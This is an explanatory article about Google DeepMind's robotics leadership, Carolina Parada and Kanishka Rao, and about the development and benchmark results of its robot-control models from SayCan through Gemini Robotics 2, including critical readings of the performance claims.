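# Carolina Parada, Kanishka Rao and the Gemini Robotics models at Google DeepMind

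## Who leads Google DeepMind's robotics team, and its models before 2025

Carolina Parada heads the robotics team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Kanishka Rao is a director in the team and one of its most quoted researchers. Since March 2025 the team has released Gemini Robotics, a family of models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. They build on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. Parada announced the newest, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). So far Google has opened it to its robotics partners, and a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines is still a proof of concept, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

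### Parada, and Vanhoucke before her

Parada comes from Venezuela and was studying engineering in Caracas when Washington State University accepted her. She earned two degrees in electrical engineering there, in 2004 and 2006, and focused on robotic control systems for the second, according to Washington State Magazine's *Making artificial intelligence smart* (2018). She then worked outside robotics for about a decade. She spent seven years in Google's speech group, working on voice search, the Google Assistant and the "Ok Google" trigger phrase, and two years at the chipmaker Nvidia, where she led the camera perception team for self-driving cars. She then returned to Google and ran the groups for robot mobility and robot vision, according to an older staff biography, Google Research's *Carolina Parada*.

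Parada's speech work is relevant to robots because much of it concerned models small and fast enough to run on a phone. One system she co-developed recognised dictation on a Nexus 5 at a median speed seven times faster than real time. In another, a small model on the device detected the trigger phrase and a larger one on a server checked the detections, which cut false triggers by 89% and raised missed ones by only 0.15%. Many robots have to work where the network is slow or absent, and the team now makes versions of its models that run on the robot itself.

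"The system learns what you give it," Parada told Washington State Magazine, discussing speech recognisers that work better for men because they were trained on more male voices.

Parada's first robotics papers at Google were about navigation. Performer-MPC (2022) combined a conventional controller, which enforces hard limits on what the robot may do, with a component that learns good behaviour from a few examples. Google Research reports that it did 40% better than the conventional controller alone at reaching its goal in cluttered spaces, and 65% better on a measure of sociability around people.

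Vincent Vanhoucke founded the robotics research team and led it before her. Like her, he worked on speech technology before robotics. Google Research's *Vincent Vanhoucke* credits him with helping to design the first large deep learning system behind Google Voice Search. MIT Technology Review's *Vincent Vanhoucke*, an earlier speaker biography, lists him as a principal scientist at Google Brain and director of Google's robotics research. Google Brain was then one of Google's two big AI laboratories, and the other, DeepMind, had its own head of robotics. The two merged in April 2023 into what Google DeepMind (2023) described as a new combined unit, and Vanhoucke ran robotics there as Senior Director. He left for Waymo, the self-driving car company, in June 2024, according to *Vincent Vanhoucke* in the business directory The Org. Google Research's page confirms the move but doesn't give the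 month.

It is less clear exactly when Parada took over. Google was calling her its head of robotics by 1 April 2025, when the company blog published *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025), which describes her team's work. She most likely succeeded Vanhoucke in the nine months after he left.

Parada is probably now a vice president, though she was still a senior director in January 2026. The episode notes of Metacast's *Redefining Robotics with Carolina Parada* (2025) list her as "Senior Director and Head of Robotics" in May 2025, and CES's *Carolina Parada* lists her as Senior Director for its January 2026 trade show. For a Paris conference that July, the speaker biography, RAISE Summit's *Carolina Parada*, also gives Senior Director, but the programme entry for her 7 July keynote, *From Language to Motion* (2026), gives "VP and Head of Robotics". The biography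 closely resembles the earlier CES one, so it may be out of date. She is head of robotics under either title.

### Rao and the rest of the team

Rao also started in speech recognition at Google. In *Exploring Architectures, Data and Units For Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Rao, Sak and Prabhavalkar (2018) studied a single neural network that replaces separate models for sound and language and transcribes speech while the person is still talking. Later that year, Rao and nineteen co-authors fitted such a recogniser onto a phone in *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018).

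Rao's Google Research bibliography suggests a move into robotics around 2019 and 2020. In 2019 Rao was still publishing on emoji prediction for phone keyboards, but a 2020 paper presented RL-CycleGAN, a method for making simulated camera images look real so that robots can practise in simulation before working in actual rooms. The bibliography also lists SayCan (2022), the first of the four projects described below. Rao is an author of all four. Press reports on the March 2025 launch gave Rao's title as principal software engineer, and by July 2026 it was director.

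The team list in Parada (2026), the July 2026 launch post titled *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, has more than two hundred names. They include Vikas Sindhwani, who works on safety and has presented that work to the press. Steven Hansen and Peng Xu signed the companion announcement, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), and Xu also co-authored SayCan and Performer-MPC. The list omits two senior people, Francesco Nori and Aaron Saunders. Nori, a former developer of the iCub humanoid, is a director of the robotics team and is based in Britain, according to Messe München's *Dr. Francesco Nori*. Saunders was previously chief technology officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and Semafor reported his hiring in *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025). The post also thanks unnamed colleagues, so both men may also have contributed.

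Google has not said publicly whom Parada reports to, but there are clues. In her July post, she thanked Jean-Baptiste Alayrac, Zoubin Ghahramani, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Demis Hassabis for their leadership and support. Under the 2023 merger plan, Ghahramani reported to Kavukcuoglu. Days after the post, Hassabis gave up day-to-day charge of Google DeepMind to become its chair, and Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis told staff about the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, and Axios reported it in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Robotics is therefore somewhere under Kavukcuoglu, with perhaps one manager in between.

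### The basic terms, with a lunchbox

Meares reported that robots running the Gemini Robotics models have packed a child's lunch when told to. This task is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

In DeepMind's system, an embodied reasoning (ER) model interprets a physical scene, plans the steps and checks progress. When a robot packs a lunch, for example, the ER model works out which objects are food, whether the box is open, what should go in first and whether the lunch is finished. It leaves the movements to another system, usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the grapes in the box" and outputs motor commands. Each command is a small action, such as moving the gripper slightly left, lowering it or closing it, and the model issues new ones several times a second as the picture changes. Parada describes the two models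 working as a pair in the 2026 version, with the ER model monitoring the job until it is done and correcting course if a step fails.

A robot's embodiment is its particular body, including its joints, sensors and hands or grippers. ALOHA, a research robot that Meares describes, has two arms with pincers. Apollo, a humanoid from Apptronik, can have five-fingered hands, each with 22 separately controllable movements. Both robots might use the same plan for the lunch, but they need different motor commands, and a skill learned on one does not automatically work on the other.

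A VLA learns a task, such as picking up a grape without crushing it, mostly by imitation. A person steers the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation, while the team records the camera images and the movements. A demonstration is one recorded example of the task done correctly. Each one takes a person, a robot and real time, so nobody can record one for every lunchbox in every kitchen. Roboticists therefore care a lot about generalization, which means success with objects, scenes or instructions that were not in the training data. For example, a robot trained to pack only a blue lunchbox should also be able to pack a red one.

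### From SayCan to Open X-Embodiment

In 2021 DeepMind's robotics chief thought robotics was ten years behind the rest of AI, according to Semafor. Google's own work up to then suggests why. In QT-Opt (2018), one of Vanhoucke's best-known projects, robots taught themselves to grasp by trial and error. They succeeded 96% of the time with objects they had never seen, according to Google Research, but learning this one skill took over 580,000 real-world attempts.

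SayCan, which Parada, Rao and Vanhoucke all worked on, asked how a robot with a repertoire of such skills could follow a vague request. Language models know a good deal about household jobs but have no idea what is in the room or what the robot can do. Asked how to clean up a spill, a language model may well suggest a vacuum cleaner that nobody owns. SayCan therefore gave it a fixed menu of skills, each with a short description ("pick up the sponge", "go to the table"), and scored every item on the menu twice. The language model estimated how likely the skill was to be a useful next step, given the request. A value function, which is a network trained on the robot's own experience, estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from where the robot now stood. The system multiplied the two numbers:

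score = (probability that the skill is useful) × (probability that it will succeed here)

The robot then carried out the skill with the highest score, added it to the record of what it had done, and scored the skills again, until the best choice was to stop. With invented numbers, "pick up the grapes" might get 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, because the grapes are still in the fridge. These multiply to 0.06. "Go to the fridge" might get 0.3 for usefulness and 0.8 for success, which multiply to 0.24, so the robot goes to the fridge.

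*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) reported that SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 test instructions in a mock kitchen and carried it out for 74%. In a real kitchen, planning success fell only slightly, to 81%, but execution success fell to 60%, so the skills were the weak part. The set of skills was fixed, and each new one needed its own training. The language model also received no camera images, so it had little chance of detecting when a skill had gone wrong.

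RT-1, short for Robotics Transformer, replaced the separate skills with one transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It was small, with about 35 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Three times a second, it took in the instruction and the last six camera images and output eleven numbers: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one to switch between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. It chose each number from 256 possible values, much as a language model chooses a word from its vocabulary.

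To collect the data, operators teleoperated 13 robots over 17 months and recorded about 130,000 demonstrations covering more than 700 instructions. In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) reported a success rate of 97% on instructions from the training set and 76% on new ones. The rate fell to 59% when they changed the background, for instance by moving to another kitchen. Removing a quarter of the tasks, which made up only 3% of the demonstrations, hurt generalization about as much as removing half of the data. Variety mattered more than volume, which is close to what Parada had said about voices.

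RT-1 could not go much beyond its demonstrations. The new instructions in the 76% figure recombined objects and actions that were already in its training data. It could not learn a movement nobody had shown it, and it had no information about objects missing from those 130,000 recordings. Its tasks also didn't require much dexterity, and were mostly picking things up, moving them, and opening and closing drawers.

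RT-2, from July 2023, was meant to supply the missing knowledge of objects. Large vision-language models had already learned from pictures and text on the web about many things no robot had ever handled. The researchers took two such models, the larger with 55 billion parameters, and wrote the robot's actions as text. Each movement became a short string of whole numbers, one for each direction of motion, which the model could produce just as it produced words. They then trained the models on a mixture of web material and the RT-1 demonstrations, so that they would learn to control the robot without losing what they had learned from the web. RT-2 was the first model to be called a vision-language-action model.

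The robot data was essentially the same as for RT-1, so the comparison is fairly clean. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports some 6,000 trials, in which the model did about as well as RT-1 on familiar tasks and nearly twice as well on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, succeeding 62% of the time against RT-1's 32%. It could also follow instructions that no demonstration covered. For example, it picked up a rock when asked for something to use as an improvised hammer.

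RT-2 had learned from the web which object to pick up, such as the rock, but it had learned how to pick things up from the demonstrations. The researchers said plainly that web training had given the robot no new movements. The largest version ran on a cluster of Google's chips in the cloud and managed only one to three commands a second, far too few for delicate handwork. RT-2 also controlled only one type of robot.

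Open X-Embodiment, published in October 2023, addressed that last restriction. Most robotics laboratories have a modest collection of demonstrations for the arm they own. Google DeepMind and academic partners pooled these into one dataset of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and retrained both RT models on a selection from it. The smaller model, RT-1-X, succeeded 50% more often on average than the methods the participating laboratories had developed for their own machines. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, though, RT-1-X did worse than a model trained on that data alone, apparently because it was too small to absorb such varied data. The larger RT-2-X did not have this problem. On skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings, it succeeded about three times as often as RT-2.

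This was good evidence that one robot can benefit from another's experience, at least among similar robots. To pool the data, the researchers had converted every robot's actions to the same seven numbers, which described the position, angle and opening of a single gripper. Seven numbers are too few to describe the actions of a humanoid with two arms and ten fingers. The researchers also did not test whether the models could control a robot that was absent from the training data.

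## The 2025 models: Gemini Robotics, On-Device and 1.5

The first Gemini Robotics model, released in March 2025, controls two arms at once and issues 50 commands a second, compared with at most three for RT-2. The paper *Gemini Robotics* (Abeyruwan, Ainslie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model works and reports the tests. Parada and Rao are among its authors.

### From an instruction to a movement

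When someone tells an ALOHA 2, the robot the team used for most of this work, to put some grapes in a box, the robot sends the instruction and its camera images over the network to the backbone, the larger part of the model, which runs in the cloud. The backbone is distilled from Gemini Robotics-ER, which DeepMind released alongside Gemini Robotics. This means it is a smaller network trained to reproduce the bigger one's outputs. Distillation and other optimisation cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The action decoder, a small network on the robot's own computer, then turns the backbone's output into motor commands. The whole process, from camera image to commands, takes about 250 milliseconds.

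That delay is long for a gripper closing on a grape, so the decoder outputs commands in chunks, each a short series of movements to perform in order. At 50 commands a second, the robot carries out about a dozen during one trip, so it can keep moving while it waits for the next chunk. But every movement is based on an image at least a quarter of a second old.

The team collected training data by teleoperating a fleet of ALOHA 2 robots for 12 months, recording thousands of hours of demonstrations across thousands of tasks. They mixed in web documents, code, images, audio and video. Parada told Meares that the industry usually trained a model on one task over and over until it could do it. Her team instead trained on a huge number of tasks and expected the model to generalize.

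### What Gemini Robotics-ER adds

Gemini Robotics-ER is a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training on physical scenes. It outputs text, much of it coordinates. When asked for the handle of a mug, it gives a point in the image as two numbers between 0 and 1000. For a grasp from above, it adds an angle for the gripper. It can also draw a three-dimensional box around an object from a single photograph, giving the object's position, size and rotation. On a standard test of this, it scored 48.3, against 30.7 for ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also beat Flash on three pointing tests, though on one of them it scored 45.0 against 63.8 for Molmo, an open model trained specially for pointing.

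The ER model can control a robot without a VLA by writing code. The researchers gave it a small library of functions for finding objects, moving the grippers and closing them. The model writes a few lines, the robot runs them, and the model receives new images and any error messages before writing more. In simulation, with 50 attempts at each of seven tasks, this worked 53% of the time, against 27% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, put the improvement at two to three times, which fits some of the tasks better than the average. On a real robot, the average was 25%, and all nine attempts at folding a dress failed. The researchers then put ten demonstrations in the prompt and had the model output gripper positions directly. The real-robot average rose to 65%, and the robot folded the dress in five of nine attempts.

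To compare models on this sort of understanding, the team wrote ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering). It has 400 multiple-choice questions about images, such as where an arm should move next or how objects are positioned relative to each other. More than a quarter of the questions need several images. In February 2025 the best Gemini 2.0 model scored 48.3% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 47.0%, a difference of about five questions. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step first, the scores rose to 54.8% and 50.5%. The Gemini scores are for general-purpose models. Gemini Robotics-ER itself scored 45.3%, according to results the team published that September.

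### "Twice as general"

At the March press briefing, Rao spoke of moving towards "general purpose robotics", The Edge Singapore reported. Rao also called the new model "twice as general", most likely based on a claim in Parada's launch post that the model on average "more than doubles performance" on a generalization benchmark compared with other leading VLAs.

The benchmark has 85 tasks on the ALOHA 2. Seventeen resemble the training data. The other 68 change the background, lighting or clutter; the wording of the instruction (with typos, say, or in Spanish); or the position, size or shape of the objects. These 68 are variations on about ten basic tasks, such as unzipping a lunch bag or folding a dress. The main measure is a progress score, which gives partial credit. In a task that involves putting grapes in a particular compartment, a robot gets 0.5 if it puts them in the wrong one and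 0.25 if it picks them up but never puts them down.

DeepMind's researchers compared Gemini Robotics with π0, a VLA from the start-up Physical Intelligence, and with a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. They retrained both on their own data and ran all the tests themselves. They took some care to make the comparison fair. Their retrained π0 did better than the public version, and they ran the models back to back in random order so that a worn motor or a change in the light would not favour one of them. They mention multiple attempts per task but don't give the number for this test, although they do for most of the others.

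A chart in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) shows success rates with no credit for partial work. Gemini Robotics scored between 0.60 and 0.75 on the three kinds of change, and the best earlier model that could run on a robot scored between 0.11 and 0.36. The doubling therefore doesn't seem to depend on partial credit.

"More than doubles performance" is a fair summary of DeepMind's own benchmark. "Twice as general" is a looser claim, because doubling the score on variations of ten tabletop tasks does not mean that a robot can do twice as many things. The rival models were also far smaller, each running on one graphics card, and DeepMind's researchers suspect that the larger model behind Gemini Robotics explains much of the gap.

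Parada's favourite example was more novel than most of the benchmark. Her team asked the robot to "slam dunk" a toy basketball, and it did so on the first try, although it had never seen the toy or anything related to basketball. The result is striking, but it is a single attempt that the team chose to talk about.

### Origami, lunch and new tasks

Without further training, Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of 20 short tasks drawn from its training data. Some of the most delicate tasks, such as inserting a shoelace, remained hard. For longer tasks, the researchers fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a narrower set of examples. They collected between 2,000 and 5,000 extra demonstrations for each of six tasks, including folding an origami fox, playing cards and packing a lunch.

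Each model got 20 attempts per job, except for a spelling game with 12. The specialised Gemini models had an average success rate of 79%. The robot packed a lunch successfully in all 20 attempts, a job that takes over two minutes and includes sliding bread into a narrow plastic bag and zipping it shut. That is impressive, though a robot that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. The starting positions also matched those in the demonstrations. In the spelling game, the robot looked at a picture and spelled the word with letter tiles. It got four of six hand-drawn pictures right after training only on printed ones.

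The best evidence for Parada's broad-training approach is a control experiment in which researchers trained the same architecture on the specialised demonstrations alone, without the thousands of other tasks. The resulting model failed at all six jobs every time.

Shorter tasks needed much less data. On seven of eight, such as sealing a container or making the first origami fold, the model succeeded more than 70% of the time with at most 100 demonstrations, which take 15 minutes to an hour to record in total. Each success rate comes from ten attempts, so a single attempt changes it by ten points. The retrained π0 did slightly better on two of the easier tasks.

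The team also fine-tuned the model for a pair of industrial-style Franka arms and for the Apollo humanoid robot. On the Franka arms it averaged 63% over four tasks, such as inserting a plug and fitting a drive belt, with 20 attempts at each, which is low for a factory. The episode notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics*, a podcast interview with two team members, also put reliability below what mass deployment would need.

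### On-Device: the same idea without a network

In June 2025 DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA that runs entirely on the robot. The robot doesn't have to wait for a server, and it keeps working when the connection drops. But the model can't use the large backbone in the cloud.

Roth wrote in *Google DeepMind's optimized AI model runs directly on robots* that On-Device could perform almost as well as the flagship. That is about right for generalization, where On-Device scored roughly 0.52 to 0.74 and the flagship 0.60 to 0.75. The gap is wider for learning new tasks. After fine-tuning on fewer than 100 demonstrations of each of seven tasks, On-Device succeeded about 68% of the time and the flagship 80%, so On-Device failed about 1.6 times as often. The best previous on-device model succeeded about 53% of the time.

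On-Device was the first of DeepMind's VLAs that outside developers could fine-tune. To teach it a new task, a developer records 50 to 100 demonstrations by teleoperation, then trains the model further on them. DeepMind supplied a software kit for this, and developers could also test the model in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, before running it on a real robot. The team had trained On-Device only for ALOHA robots and later adapted it to the Franka arms and Apollo, using a separate copy of the model for each kind of robot.

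### Gemini Robotics 1.5 and the laundry

Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, controls all three kinds of robot with a single set of parameters. Before it outputs motor commands, it writes a line or two of plain-text reasoning about what to do next and adds the text to its input. Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, call the model a "thinking" VLA.

In the Ars Technica article *Google DeepMind unveils its first "thinking" robotics AI*, Rao used the example of sorting laundry to explain the purpose of writing thoughts down. People rely on many intuitive thoughts about how to sort clothes, Rao said, but "robots don't have this intuition". The written thoughts are meant to make up for this.

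With both 2025 models working together, the job goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone asks the robot to sort the laundry by colour. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the new ER model, receives the request and pictures of the pile. It can search the web if it needs more information, which it hardly does here.
2. The ER model turns the request into steps in ordinary language, such as putting the red sweater in the black bin.
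3. The VLA breaks this step into smaller ones, such as picking up the sweater, and then into movements, such as pulling the sweater closer so that it is easier to grasp.
4. The VLA outputs the motor commands, takes in new images and writes its next line.
5. The ER model checks whether the step is complete and either sends the next one or changes the plan.

The two models' roles overlap. In the laundry video that Parada (2025) describes in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, the VLA itself infers that white clothes go in the white bin and everything else in the black one.

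The researchers tested whether the written reasoning helps by running the same model with it switched on and off, on jobs with several steps. One was a version of the laundry task, in which Apollo had to put three coloured shirts in a black box and then a white shirt in a white box, earning a quarter of a point for each shirt. Another swapped the boxes, so matching by colour would be wrong. The reasoning produced what the researchers call a "sizable" improvement in progress scores. They say it helps because it splits one hard problem into two easier ones. Turning a vague instruction into "move the gripper left" is a language problem, which Gemini is good at, and turning "move the gripper left" into motor commands is fairly simple.

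The text can also help the robot recover from mistakes. In one run, a water bottle slipped from Apollo's right hand and landed near its left, and the model's next line was to pick it up with the left hand. The researchers add that people can read the text to predict what the robot will do, which would make the robot safer. They give examples of this but don't report how often the movements match the text.

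### Motion transfer

Motion transfer is DeepMind's name for the training method that lets skills learned on one robot body work on another. It is meant to line up the movements of different robots so that the model learns what they have in common. The researchers give few details about how it works, so outsiders can judge it only by its results.

The team trained three versions of the VLA: one on a single robot's data, one on data from all three robots, and one on data from all three with motion transfer. They then gave the robots a total of 28 tasks, each covered only by another robot's demonstrations. For example, the ALOHA robot had to unhook a brush from an upright board. Nearly all the ALOHA demonstrations took place on a tabletop and none showed anything similar, but the Franka demonstrations included tools hanging on such a board.

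Models that had trained on one robot's data did poorly. How much the other robots' data helped depended on how much the robot already had:

- **ALOHA**, with plenty of data, gained little from the extra data alone and more once the researchers added motion transfer.
- **Franka**, with a moderate amount, gained from both.
- **Apollo**, with very little, gained the most from the extra data, but motion transfer itself added less. The researchers suspect that a humanoid is too different from the other two for the method to line them up well.

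Parada went further in her launch post, writing that tasks the team had shown only to ALOHA 2 "also just work" on Apollo and the Franka arms, and vice versa. The experiments show robots completing whole tasks that had been demonstrated only on other robots, which is an advance on Open X-Embodiment, where the robots were more alike. But "just work" suggests a reliability that the researchers don't claim, and they did not test whether skills learned on Apollo transfer to ALOHA 2. All three robots were also in the training data, so the tests don't show whether the model can run an unfamiliar robot.

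The wider benchmark had grown to 230 tasks. On ALOHA, Gemini Robotics 1.5 beat the March model on all the kinds of change tested earlier and on a new category, unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. On the other two robots, the researchers compared it with On-Device, but they acknowledge that this was not like for like because On-Device had trained on less data.

### ER 1.5 in charge

Eight longer jobs tested the two models together. Three required the ER model to search the web. In one, a vegetarian with a nut allergy asked the robot to put all the food they couldn't eat in a basket. Others tested memory (e.g. swapping two objects) or planning (e.g. a nine-step job with blocks and a drawer).

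The researchers compared three arrangements. The VLA working alone, with its written reasoning on, reached progress scores of up to 44%. With ER 1.5 directing it, scores were often near 80%. The third arrangement put Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, in the ER model's place, and on the more complex jobs it made only about half as much progress as ER 1.5. The failures show where the difference lay:

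| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash directing | ER 1.5 directing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA could not do the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better planning, which is good evidence for using a specialised ER model. The progress scores slightly overstate how well the robots did. In the allergy task, a third of the points are for avoiding unrelated actions, so a robot that never moved would apparently score 33%. The team had also given the VLA extra training on the Franka arms for these tests.

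DeepMind described ER 1.5 as state of the art in embodied reasoning, based on 15 academic benchmarks on which it averaged 62.8, against 60.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The lead came almost entirely from pointing, where ER 1.5 scored higher on all four tests. GPT-5 scored higher on ten of the 11 question-answering tests, including DeepMind's own ERQA, where it scored 59.0% to ER 1.5's 54.8%. Pointing may well matter more for a robot that has to reach for things, but ER 1.5 was not better at every kind of physical reasoning.

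Gemini Robotics 1.5 improved the robots' planning more than their dexterity, which the researchers write "remains on par with the previous generation". They proposed to improve dexterity with new architectures and with reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error.

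## The 2026 models, the Apptronik partnership and the factory trial

Apptronik, a company in Austin, Texas, makes Apollo, the humanoid that had the least training data of its own in the 2025 experiments. Apptronik and Google DeepMind announced their partnership in December 2024, and Google invested in Apptronik's $350 million funding round two months later. Apptronik supplies the robots and a growing amount of training data, and DeepMind supplies the models.

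By March 2025 Mercedes-Benz had invested in Apptronik and was testing Apollo robots with DeepMind software at its Digital Factory Campus in Berlin, according to Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* (2025). The tests involved logistics work such as carrying components. The carmaker was already planning to use humanoids across its American and European production lines.

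In July 2026 Apptronik introduced a new humanoid, Apollo 2, and opened Robot Park, a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin. Apollo 2 robots collect real-world data there for training with DeepMind, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Apptronik открыла Robot Park в Остине и представила Apollo 2*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that the data comes from industrial and logistics work. This should ease the shortage of humanoid data, which motion transfer had done little to reduce.

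DeepMind also works with Boston Dynamics, which Google once owned and which now belongs to Hyundai. The two companies announced their agreement at the CES trade show in January 2026. They planned to put Gemini Robotics on the humanoid Atlas and the four-legged Spot, and to test Atlas in Hyundai car factories within months, according to Knight's *Google Gemini Is Taking Control of Humanoid Robots on Auto Factory Floors* (2026).

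One early result of this work was gauge reading, which DeepMind developed with Boston Dynamics for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, released in April 2026. Factories have many instruments that somebody has to walk up to and look at, and checking them is a sensible first job for a walking robot because it requires no dexterity. To read a dial, a model has to find the needle, work out which marks it lies between, and apply the right scale and units. ER 1.6 could read circular dials and sight glasses, the small windows that show the level of liquid in a tank. Its successor, ER 2, can also read digital displays, rulers and thermometers, and Hansen and Xu report testing it on ten types of instrument.

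### The watering can

DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. Earlier versions had controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for jobs at a table. The new VLA controls the whole robot, including the legs.

Parada illustrates this with an example in which someone tells Apollo 2 to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves, bends down and puts it in the bin. Unlike a robot fixed in front of a table, which only has to move its arms to things within reach, a walking robot has to stop within reach of the can and keep its balance while using its hands, because every bend or stretch shifts its weight. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

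The other main change is that Gemini Robotics 2 can control a five-fingered hand, the SharpaWave. According to gmagazine, the same trained model also works with a second type of hand on Apollo 2 and with the two-fingered grippers of the Franka Duo, a two-armed robot.

DeepMind published success rates by task, which Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reproduce in part:

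| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hand | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
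| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

If a watering can is a typical object, Apollo 2 would fail to pick it up from the table about one time in three, before moving towards the shelves. It does worse with objects on the floor, where much household clutter ends up.

Parada's launch post gives tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag as examples of what the five-fingered hand can now do. The hand fails at these tasks more often than it succeeds. DeepMind acknowledged in a chart caption, quoted by eesel AI, that multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging".

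The same robot, using the same hand, succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% of the time at screwing one in. eesel AI points out that unscrewing a bulb is forgiving, whereas screwing one in requires keeping it aligned while turning it.

eesel AI also argues that more fingers led to worse results on fine work, comparing the gripper's 89.6% on insertion with the hand's 40% on the ziplock bag. Those are different tasks, and a floppy bag is harder to handle than a rigid part. But the March 2025 model, using simple pincers, zipped a bag shut in all 20 of its lunch-packing attempts. That version had thousands of extra demonstrations of the job, so this comparison isn't clean either. Still, it suggests that a five-fingered hand is not yet the best tool for the bag.

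These percentages are also rough. All five results for the SharpaWave hand are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If so, the true success rate for screwing in a bulb could plausibly be from about 20% to 55%.

### Knowing when to stop, and working in pairs

Gemini Robotics ER 2, the new embodied reasoning model, still plans the job and leaves the movements to a VLA. The main difference is that it can follow continuous video and reason about the next step while the robot carries out the current one, whereas earlier systems tended to stop to reason between steps. In one demonstration, it directed Spot to fetch popcorn using Boston Dynamics' navigation and arm controls instead of a DeepMind VLA.

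Hansen and Xu report two tests of how well ER 2 follows a job's progress. In the first, the model looked at frames from a video and put each in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. The other models they tested did worse, but a robot relying on single frames from ER 2 would still misjudge its progress fairly often.

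In the second test, the model had to identify important moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3% for accuracy and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. An error of that size hardly matters when tightening a bulb, but it might when filling a cup that is nearly full. Much larger models did about as well, but ER 2 ran four times as fast, which is a good reason to keep a specialised model for this work.

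The researchers also compared how well ER 2 and ER 1.6 directed three kinds of robot: a real one controlled by a VLA, a simulated one, and one teleoperated by a person. ER 2 did better with all three. A skilled teleoperator rarely fumbles, so most of the remaining failures in that setup should come from bad planning.

ER 2 can also direct a team of robots. In DeepMind's demonstration, Apollo 2 and a Franka Duo divide up a job and hand over to each other. The idea is that a humanoid can walk to the shelves while a robot with steadier grippers does the fiddly part. Hansen and Xu give no success rate for teamwork, so the demonstration is the only evidence so far.

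### A new robot in a few hours

The 2025 experiments did not show whether a model could learn to control a robot absent from its original training data. On-Device 2, the smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, is the best evidence so far that it can. Parada says adapting it to a new two-armed robot takes a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors.

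DeepMind tested this on two robots that the model met only in this last stage of training: the SO101, a cheap open-source arm, and a robot from the company Dexmate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) gives the results as the amount of data grew:

| Robot | On-Device 2, least to most data | First On-Device model, least to most data |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 6.7% to 53.3% | 0% to 6.7% |
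| Dexmate | 24.4% to 75.6% | 13.3% to 33.3% |

On the SO101, the old model barely learned anything, while the new one succeeded about half the time. The chart measures data in hours per task, which suggests that a developer needs new examples for each task rather than a single set for the robot.

Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, goes beyond these results by advertising adaptation within hours to every kind of two-armed robot, including humanoids. The model card for On-Device 2 lists controlling robots with many joints and handling tasks unlike those in the training data as known limitations. The tests mostly involved stationary two-armed robots, and whole-body control was outside the model's scope. A developer with a pair of simple arms has good reason to try On-Device 2, but the full-size model is probably a better choice for a humanoid.

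### "Physical AGI" and dexterity

Parada said in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that she aims to build "the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". Manufacturers would supply the body and DeepMind's models the ability to understand instructions and act on them, roughly as phones from different makers share an operating system. In her July post, she calls Gemini Robotics 2 a milestone towards "solving AGI in the physical world". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks. The physical version would presumably be a robot that can do most of what people do with their bodies. Rao shares this ambition and wrote in October of "accelerating progress toward physical AGI".

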